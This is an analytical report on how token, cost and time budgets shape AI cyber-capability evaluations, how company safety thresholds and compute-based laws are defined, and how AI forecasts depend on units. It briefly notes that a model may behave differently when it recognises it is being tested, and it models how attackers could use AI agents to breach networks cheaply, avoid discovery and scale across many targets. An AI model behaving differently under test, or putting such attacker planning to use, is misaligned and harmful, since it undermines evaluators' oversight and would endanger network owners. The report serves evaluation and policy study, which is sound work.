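The effect of a budget limit is easiest to see on a single long task. Folkerts and colleagues describe *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step cyberattack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

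### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model solves half of a 100-task suite. The suite has 30 short tasks that need 1 million tokens each, 30 medium ones that need 8 million, and 40 long ones that need 40 million. With enough tokens, a new model solves 90% of the short tasks, 70% of the medium ones and 50% of the long ones. An older model solves 80%, 40% and 5%.

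| Token limit per task | New model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 27% | 24% |
| 10 million | 48% | 36% |
| 50 million | 68% | 38% |

The new model is below the threshold at 10 million tokens and well above it at 50 million. The older model stays below at every limit. At 2.5 million tokens, the two models look almost equally capable because the limit interrupts the tasks that separate them.

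AISI kept the 2.5-million limit partly so that it could compare models over time. But the limit holds back models that can do long tasks more than those that can't, so it can understate improvement over time. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range, especially when the results inform safety thresholds.

### Where more tokens bought little

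A larger budget doesn't help on every kind of test. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software compacted the history when it grew too long. The table averages the gains over all six models and both conditions.

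| Benchmark | Token limit raised from | To | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

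The starting points are the highest token limits that other evaluators typically use. The gains in software are small partly because those limits were already generous. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

On HealthBench, by contrast, a token limit 625 times as high made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where feedback is weak. The models also used little of the extra allowance. At least 99.5% of attempts ended because the model had begun repeating its answers.

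More attempts did help on HealthBench. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten independent attempts and counted only the best, the share of answers above a pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. But a user without medical expertise might not recognise the best of the ten.

A flat curve can mean that a model has reached its limit, stopped working on the task, or nearly finished the test. On *The Last Ones*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, levelled off at a low score, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one.

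### Whose budget should the test use?

A tester's budget is a poor guide to an attacker's, because a tester has to spread money over many tasks. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each task in the 71-task suite that McFadyen and colleagues describe would cost about $3,550. An attacker could spend the same amount on a single target.

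An ordinary user can also afford $10. At the same price per token, the 2.5-million-token limit comes to about 50 cents, so it underestimates even what a casual user could do. Low budgets are still informative because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they show which abilities are within reach of people with few resources, while high budgets show what well-resourced groups could achieve.

For a well-funded state, the cost of running a model may hardly matter, so the useful question is whether performance has stopped rising as the budget grows. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on AI risk, finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens for models from every period it examined, and that this number has grown over time. MIRI also estimates that a model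 needs about 25 times as much compute when it is run to match one trained with ten times the compute. A state with access only to a weaker model could therefore close part of the gap by spending more on running it.

MIRI found no consistent trend in how much models gain per token, but AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute. Both findings could be right if newer models mainly keep improving for longer, though the two groups also used different tests.

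When one long attempt plateaus, a large budget may still be able to achieve more. Liu and colleagues start a fresh session when an agent's returns fall off. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten attempts beat one on SWE-Bench Pro only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens, since each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

What counts as a large budget also changes quickly. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026) gives the typical costs and times in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

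| Model | Median cost of a success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 15.4 hours |

With a $200 limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least half its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in at most half. Without a limit, both score 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar fall in cost one generation earlier, on tests with real software. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

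A published score often doesn't show whose budget it reflects. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for their five main benchmarks and found that 69% reported no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit.

### Which resource would run out first?

A test is most informative about a threat when it measures the resource whose shortage would stop the attacker. The matches in this table are a proposal, and some of the illustrative numbers are invented.

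| Threat | Limiting resource | Useful result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker with little money | Money | Cost per success |
| Target that may notice failures | Attempts | Chance of success before discovery |
| Race against repairs | Wall-clock time | Share of attempts that succeed before a deadline |
| Many operations at once | Instance-hours | Successes per 1,000 instance-hours |

Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. In AISI's and Irregular's tests, the cost per success fell at first as the budget rose, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It rose again once most of the extra spending went on attempts that had already gone wrong.

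AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a large enough difference to cross a threshold. If tokens cost $0.20 per million and every attempt uses its full budget, a success costs an average of $8 at the lower limit and $33 at the higher one. An attacker who has little money and doesn't care which target they breach would prefer the short attempts. This assumes that all targets are equally difficult, so that a failed attempt is worth repeating.

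**Attempts.** The order reverses if failures can alert the target. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that someone notices a failure and ends the operation. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds before discovery with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With d at 10%, the short attempts succeed 34% of the time and the long ones 81%. The same model is therefore more dangerous to a watchful target when it makes long attempts, even though that budget looked worse on cost. METR makes the related point that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

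Tests should record both p and d. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents' results on realistic simulated networks varied greatly from run to run, and that the agents left warning signals when defences were active. A count of successes among many attempts would not show which failures a real defender might have seen.

**Wall-clock time.** When a software flaw becomes known, attackers may be able to exploit it only until the owner repairs it. If the repair takes 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy would be fast enough and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would not, even though both models always succeed eventually.

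Spending more tokens doesn't reliably save time. *CAIRN* (2026) compared a team of agents working in parallel with a single agent. On hard maths problems, the team cut the average time from 53 minutes to 27 but used nearly five times as many tokens. On cyber exercises, the team used nearly four times as many tokens and took 16% longer. A token budget is therefore a poor substitute for a time limit when speed matters.

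Instance-hours matter when an attacker wants to reach many targets, because the limit may then be how many copies of the model can run. If one copy needs 15.4 hours and $168 per network, attacking a thousand networks takes 15,400 instance-hours and costs $168,000. A thousand copies would finish in less than a day, while ten would take 64 days. Restricting access to chips or closing suspicious accounts would slow this kind of attack considerably, but would do little against someone who needs only one success.

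### Do very large budgets overstate the risk?

Many criminals could afford the median of $168 for the hardest network AISI has built. This weakens one objection to testing with very large budgets, which is that few attackers would spend so much.

A more serious objection is that a long attempt may succeed only because nobody interferes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the result.

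Active defence can make attacks much less successful. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI agents to attack simulated networks. With no active defence, the agents succeeded 41–100% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network of 15 machines, the attacker compromised none of them and the defender contained the attack within 48 minutes. On a simulated business network, the defence tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

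A low token limit is a bad substitute for a defender because it stops long attempts rather than noticeable ones, and a long, careful attempt may attract less attention than a short, clumsy one. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that relevant tests probably need active defenders. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. In May, AISI was planning to add active defences to its own ranges.

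The choice of unit would still matter in those tests. If a defender tripled GPT-6.2 Astra's time on Zero Energy, the median attempt would take about 46 hours and, at the same hourly cost, about $500. The extra $336 would deter few attackers, but the extra 31 hours could give a security team time to respond.

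## What do company and legal thresholds count in?

AI companies set their thresholds for automated AI research in calendar time, human labour and money, while the main laws count training compute. But AI could double the pace of algorithmic progress for a year without crossing Anthropic's threshold or OpenAI's. A model can also become far more capable after training without getting any closer to a legal threshold.

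Companies closely watch a model's ability to speed up AI research because it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner. The main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026).

| Company | Threshold | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 | Labour and money |
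| Anthropic | AI progress doubles its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research | Progress per year |
| OpenAI (High) | Same effect as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Labour |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | None given |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Wall-clock time |
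| Google (acceleration level 1) | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Progress per year, with no figure |
| Google (automation level 1) | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Labour and money |

OpenAI's Critical level needs only one of its two conditions, and the same is true of Anthropic's threshold.

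The two tests for replacing researchers differ mainly in how much the AI may cost. If a research staff costs $1 billion a year, Anthropic's test covers AI that could do the same work for up to $5 billion, while Google's requires a cost close to $1 billion. This difference matters less if prices fall quickly. If the cost of the AI fell tenfold each year, it would reach $5 billion about eight months before it reached $1 billion. Google specifies "all-inclusive" costs, but Anthropic doesn't define which costs count. Neither company limits how long the AI may take.

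Google also explains why it can judge these levels partly from its own records. A company testing for misuse has to allow for outsiders who put more effort into getting results from the model than its testers did. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so the speed of its own research is direct evidence. Using this evidence avoids much of the problem of choosing a test budget, but it is available only once the model is in use.

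### What doubling the rate of progress means

Under Anthropic's definition, the rate of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years did at the old pace. Its example starts from a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute, the product of the two, rises ninefold. Two such years would raise it 81-fold (9 × 9), so one year at double the rate would do the same.

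Because growth compounds, the rate depends on the logarithm of the yearly increase:

rate relative to baseline = ln(actual yearly growth) / ln(baseline yearly growth).

For 81-fold growth, this ratio is ln 81 / ln 9 = 2. An 18-fold rise is only about 1.3 times the baseline rate, even though 18 is twice 9.

The 81-fold figure is an illustration. Anthropic's threshold requires progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" to double, but Anthropic does not say how to measure that progress. If Anthropic used METR's time horizon, which doubles about every 3.6 months, the horizon would have to double every 1.8 months. The result could also depend on the test budget, since AISI's cyber trend became about 60% steeper when AISI raised the token limit.

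The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, so a company that reached 81-fold growth only by increasing its compute 27-fold instead of threefold would not qualify. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen.

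Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, because the earlier wording could also refer to researchers' productivity. Doubling the amount of research work may not double progress, for instance if the extra researchers have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments. The agent-workdays that OpenAI reports also measure research input rather than progress.

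In the July version, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose compute stops growing, but AI makes algorithms improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. Effective compute still rises by the usual ninefold. Without AI it would have risen only threefold, so AI has doubled what the rate of progress would have been. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that progress may continue at the same pace if the slowdown keeps offsetting AI's contribution, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

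This is reasonable if the slowdown lasts. But if compute growth recovered to threefold a year, progress would jump to 27-fold with no change in the AI's ability. Even at an ordinary pace of progress, a company could also lose track of what its AI researchers were doing. Anthropic covers that danger with a separate threshold for heavily used AI systems that could carry out sabotage. It admits that the acceleration threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

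### A year of 27-fold growth

If compute keeps growing threefold a year and AI doubles only the rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year, and combined growth is 3 × 9 = 27-fold. That is ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5 times the baseline rate, below both Anthropic's twofold threshold and OpenAI's fivefold one.

OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. That is one-fifth of the 2024 time, so the original time was about 20 weeks. The table shows how long a generation would take if each one needed the same proportional rise in effective compute.

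| Rate of algorithmic progress | Algorithmic gain in a year | Effective compute gain | Overall rate | Time per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 9× | 1× | 20 weeks |
| 2× baseline | 9× | 27× | 1.5× | 13 weeks |
| 3× baseline | 27× | 81× | 2× | 10 weeks |
| 9× baseline | 19,683× | 59,049× | 5× | 4 weeks |

In this example, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast to reach Anthropic's threshold, and nine times as fast for several months to reach OpenAI's. The thresholds are so far apart because compute, which supplies half the baseline progress, continues to grow at its old pace.

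If AI contributes only research labour, the amount of labour needed may be larger still. If, for illustration, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and a ninefold increase takes 81 times. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, total labour would be 4.1 times the human amount, even on the generous assumption that both kinds of workday are equally productive. The square root of 4.1 is about 2, so algorithmic progress would roughly double, which gives the 27-fold year.

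The conversion is less reliable for OpenAI than for Anthropic. By the table's conversion, 20 weeks at the baseline rate raises effective compute only 2.3-fold, which may not capture the step from o1 to o3. OpenAI trained both models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and the gains from that training are hard to express as effective compute.

### Is OpenAI's line too late, and can anyone measure it?

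*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that the fivefold line would come too late. Taking "several months" to mean six, it estimates that OpenAI could make roughly three years of progress before crossing the line. Six months at fivefold speed would equal 2.5 years at the 2024 pace, or a 243-fold rise in effective compute in the example above. Progress made while accelerating to that speed would add more. The post also predicts that acceleration will continue past fivefold, which would make the delay more harmful.

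OpenAI's Critical level has another condition, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. A company could in principle detect such an agent before progress sped up. The post dismisses this condition because a model that already does research better than the best people leaves little time to respond, and because OpenAI provides no test for it.

The post compares the fivefold line unfavourably with Anthropic's twofold one, but crossing OpenAI's later line would trigger a stronger response. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. Anthropic would have to get an outside review of its risk report if it left important information out of the public version. It also lists safety measures it plans to take and recommends much stricter ones for the whole industry, but it does not promise to follow the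 stricter ones on its own. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The post also criticises an exception in OpenAI's policy, which may let the company lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection.

Measurement is the more serious problem. The post points out that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and gives no way to tell whether two steps between models are the same size. For comparison, it cites Epoch AI's estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms improve, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which are even harder to measure.

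Lowering the threshold from a fivefold to a twofold acceleration would give an earlier warning, but the same uncertainty would also make it harder to tell a real crossing from a false alarm. A threefold error could hide a doubling of the rate or make one appear when none had happened. A fivefold acceleration would be easier to distinguish from noise, although a few months of data on new models would probably give a wider interval than Epoch AI's.

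The post also objects that OpenAI judges its own results. The system card for GPT-5.5, a document on the model's abilities and safety, reports outside evaluations for two of the three risk categories OpenAI formally tracks, but not for self-improvement. Anthropic, too, has had trouble with such judgments. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

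As a remedy, the post proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. Two months, or about 350 hours of full-time work, is the post's rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The best models had a reported horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and would reach 350 hours about 11 months later if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months.

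This proposal is numerical, and an outsider could check the result before research sped up. But it replaces a measure of progress with a measure of labour. A model could complete two-month tasks with clear instructions and still be poor at deciding which research to do. METR's time horizon can also be far longer than the real company assignments that agents can complete, as it was at OpenAI.

OpenAI did not answer in the comments under the post. Its framework contains a partial defence, because the High level is supposed to give early warning and prompt investment in safety before a model becomes Critical. But for self-improvement, the only safeguard OpenAI lists at the High level is stronger security.

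OpenAI has since shown that it can act before it has months of evidence. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed down in the summer, after a security incident and preliminary signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in September. The cybersecurity level describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so a company can test for it directly, unlike a level that depends on months of sustained acceleration.

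### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for measurements that all developers would share, and in November the company proposed one such measurement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. OpenAI wants to use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

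Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A threshold in perplexity would mark a level of ability without specifying time or budget. Checking it would take little compute, and companies could plot perplexity over time to see whether progress was accelerating. They would need to test every model on the same text, which none had seen in training, and use a common unit such as bits per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

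But perplexity wouldn't reflect much of what has recently made models more capable. Giving an agent a larger test-time budget or a better harness doesn't change its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

OpenAI has not chosen the first cutoff. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but ai-today.org notes that OpenAI does not say what evidence would pass. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*. That is a fair description of a threshold without a number, but it would not apply if developers agreed on a number.

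### When Anthropic counted in effective compute

Anthropic's earlier policies used effective compute to decide when to test a model. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Post-training is the fine-tuning and other work that follows pretraining. Anthropic had extended the time limit from three months because the shorter interval led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

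A trigger based on effective compute has the advantage of prompting tests sooner when progress is faster. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would usually come first. At 81-fold growth, the same rise takes 3.8 months. A fixed six-month interval would let effective compute rise threefold between tests at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one.

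The original policy also required tests to give warning early enough that a model would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the figure for this buffer in 2024 because its methods could not reliably predict what a model could do after that much scaling.

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The schedule therefore depends on the calendar and on Anthropic's judgment of how capable a new model is.

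### Why laws count training compute

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the laws use compute to determine which models they cover.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users.

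California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework that includes the capability thresholds they use. The law lets each company define what counts as dangerous. New York's law also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

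Before a training run begins, a developer can estimate its compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six.

The last two rows of the table are invented.

| Model | Operations | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: 37 billion weights in use for each token, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 200 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
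| 1 trillion weights, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The hardware provides a second check. If an H100 GPU achieves 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 20,000 of them need about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $140 million. A developer has to reserve the chips and the money well in advance. An inspector can calculate an upper limit on the operations from the number of chips and the length of the run.

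A count of operations avoids several problems with capability tests. A capability test cannot be run until there is a model to test, and its result depends on the harness, the budget and the tester's skill. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute is a good first filter because it correlates with capability and risk and is cheap to measure before deployment. They did not want it to determine which safeguards a model needs. A filter can spare small developers the cost of an evaluation, and evaluations can then be used to judge how dangerous the remaining models are.

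Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the opposite in the same year. She held that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones as training methods and data improved.

### What a count of training compute misses

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A few weeks later, a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching even the EU's threshold of 10^25. Growing budgets will also push more ordinary models above the threshold. The law would then cover many models that are no longer near the frontier, but miss small ones with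 abilities that once worried its drafters.

A threshold in effective compute would correct for this, but someone would have to measure the gains from better algorithms, and Epoch AI's estimate of those gains spans a factor of three. Raw compute is easy to verify largely because it excludes these gains.

Distillation creates a similar gap, because a small model can gain abilities from its teacher model that took far more compute to create than its own training run used.

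The largest omission is the computation used to run a model after training. In AISI's cyber tests, models did much better with more tokens and no further training. If MIRI's estimate of the trade-off holds at this scale, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations could match one at California's threshold when run with about 25 times as much computation. Neither law would count the extra operations as training.

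Training compute is also the same whether a developer runs one copy of a model or a million. But running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight it uses, so an attempt of 50 million tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.7 × 10^18 operations. Roughly 900,000 such attempts would use as much compute as training the model did.

Defenders of the legal thresholds can answer some of these objections. Both laws count compute used for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and California requires an annual review of its definitions from 2027. A developer who has spent $140 million training a model near the frontier has probably built something worth testing, even if its abilities later change.

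Those answers work best for the largest developers, who would cross almost any compute threshold, and less well for a capable open-weight model below 10^25 operations. Adding the compute used to run a model to the legal total would not be a simple fix, because the amount depends on what users do after release. The regulator could no longer know the total before training begins, and once the weights are public, the developer may have no way to count it.

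## How do forecasts change when the unit changes?

To predict when AI will reach some level of ability, forecasters convert experience into compute, compute into ability, or research labour into progress. Each of these unit conversions can move the predicted date by years. In the best-known early forecast, raising the experience needed per training sample from one second to one year multiplies the estimated training compute by about 30 million. In a forecast from December 2026, a six-week delay to a training run postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

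### Seconds or years per sample

The first forecasters of this kind asked when computers would perform as many operations per second as a brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec used this method to predict that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, would arrive in 2010. In 1999, he moved the date to 2040.

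Cotra, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), asked instead how much compute it would take to train a network comparable to the brain. This became known as the biological anchors report. In simplified form, its main formula is

training compute = F × H × D.

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience. D is the number of samples it needs, which grows with the number of weights. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the network has helped. H is about a second for a network that predicts the next word, and might be a year for one that learns to run a company from its annual profits.

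The table uses round numbers for illustration: 10^16 operations per second and 10^14 samples.

| Experience per sample | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10^30 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^33 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^34 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10^37 |

Going from the top row to the bottom takes nearly 16 years if effective compute grows threefold a year, and about eight if it grows ninefold. Cotra did not know the right value of H and spread probability over a wide range.

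The formula assumes that longer samples don't change how many samples the network needs. Theorists have found much the same for small tasks with fixed rules, where longer episodes multiply the total steps but hardly change the number of episodes needed. H depends on how soon useful feedback arrives as well as on the length of the task. In a month-long project, the learner can get useful feedback within minutes if a program checks every step, but H may be close to a month if the only feedback is a pass or fail at the end.

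The report's median date was 2050, which now looks late. One reason is that Cotra underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, according to an analysis of data from 2020 to 2025 cited in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* A later model by Tom Davidson, which also used the brain to estimate the compute needed, originally gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

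The evidence on H is less direct. Language models learn mostly from predicting the next token, and reinforcement learning on whole tasks becomes impractical when each attempt takes many hours. Yet the best agents can complete software tasks that take a person a week, so at least in software, long tasks have not required equally long training samples. Agents still contribute little to high-level research planning, where feedback is slow, so H may matter more there.

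Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* discusses objections from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejected the choice of unit altogether. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's use of compute is no better a guide, because a machine may use compute in a completely different way. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute numbers in the table. It does less to undermine the general idea that more compute brings more ability, which forecasters can now test on actual models.

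### Plotting progress against the date or against compute

METR plots time horizon against calendar date, and extending the trend assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses compute instead of the date.

They distinguish training compute from experimental compute, which researchers use to test new algorithms. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experimental compute and on how hard new ideas have become to find. After a short adjustment period, this gives

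growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + s × growth of experimental compute).

Growth is again the logarithm of the yearly increase. The constant γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, which the paper estimates at about 0.45. The constant s is the growth in algorithmic efficiency per unit of growth in experimental compute. The paper takes its value, about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI.

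If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon grows 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.89, times as fast as compute.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of time horizon | Doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.4× | 7 months |
| 2× | 1.8× | 14 months |
| 1.4× | 1.4× | 27 months |

The first row is close to METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Halving the growth of compute, for example from 4× to 2×, halves the growth of the horizon.

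A slowdown delays distant milestones most. Suppose growth halves three years from now. A milestone two years away is unaffected, one four years away arrives after five years, and one ten years away arrives after 17. Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, which takes longer to reach, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

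From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, so past horizons fit a trend in compute as well as they fit a trend in calendar time. To separate the two, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. But they compared only two families and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

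AI had already reached a one-week horizon by November 2026. The horizon was then doubling about every 3.6 months, which under this formula would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Compute may have grown faster than before, but the formula also leaves out other possible causes, such as larger test-time budgets, which made AISI's cyber trend steeper, and AI's own contribution to research.

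Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out research labour, assuming that compute, rather than people or AI agents, limits algorithmic progress. When they add human staff to the model, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This correction is small while staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, but it could be much larger if a company can add the equivalent of thousands of researchers by running more copies of a model.

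### The progress multiplier

Forecasts that include AI's contribution to research usually express it as a multiplier. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the scenario. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore makes overall progress only about 1.25 times as fast. The multiplier also differs from labour uplift, the factor by which AI increases the amount of research work a company can do.

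The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, has since built a model that calculates the multiplier instead of relying on a direct guess:

1. The model adds the coding done by AI to the coding done by people, with diminishing returns to extra workers.
2. It combines this labour with experimental compute to find how many experiments the company can run.
3. It multiplies by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI gradually takes over this work too.
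4. The resulting research effort improves the software, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.
5. Better software and more training compute produce a more capable AI system, which returns to step 1.

With typical settings, the December 2025 model predicted that AI would fully automate coding in 2032, while the group's previous model had predicted 2027 or 2028. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes most of the change to how the newer model handles research automation, including lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

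That version used METR's time horizons to set the ability needed for full automation. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project switched its preferred measure to coding uplift, because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers. In a simplified calculation, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles coding productivity (an uplift of 2), that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

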